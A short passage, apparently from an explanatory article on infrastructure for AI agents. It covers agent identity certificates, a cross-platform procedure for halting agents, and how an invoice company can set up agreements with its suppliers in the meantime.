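Identity is the best place to start, because reputation, shared logs and penalties all depend on it. Let's Encrypt is an encouraging precedent. It issues free, automatic certificates that let browsers verify websites, and these became nearly universal. Nobody has taken on the same job for agents. It would be harder in one respect, because an issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone that it has withdrawn an identity. Current systems therefore make identities expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

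Of these measures, a procedure for halting agents across platforms most needs government involvement. An operator that shut down a shared registry to stop an attack would interrupt thousands of innocent businesses, and it is unclear whether the law would protect the operator from their claims. Reid and colleagues argue for building such mechanisms early, because they may be very expensive or impossible to add once large numbers of agents depend on the infrastructure.

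The invoice company doesn't have to wait for any of this before dealing with suppliers it already knows. It can agree with its largest suppliers on what each field of an invoice means, who is responsible for each agent, how long both sides keep their logs, and how either side can cancel a mistaken order. It can send invoices from agents outside these agreements to a clerk.
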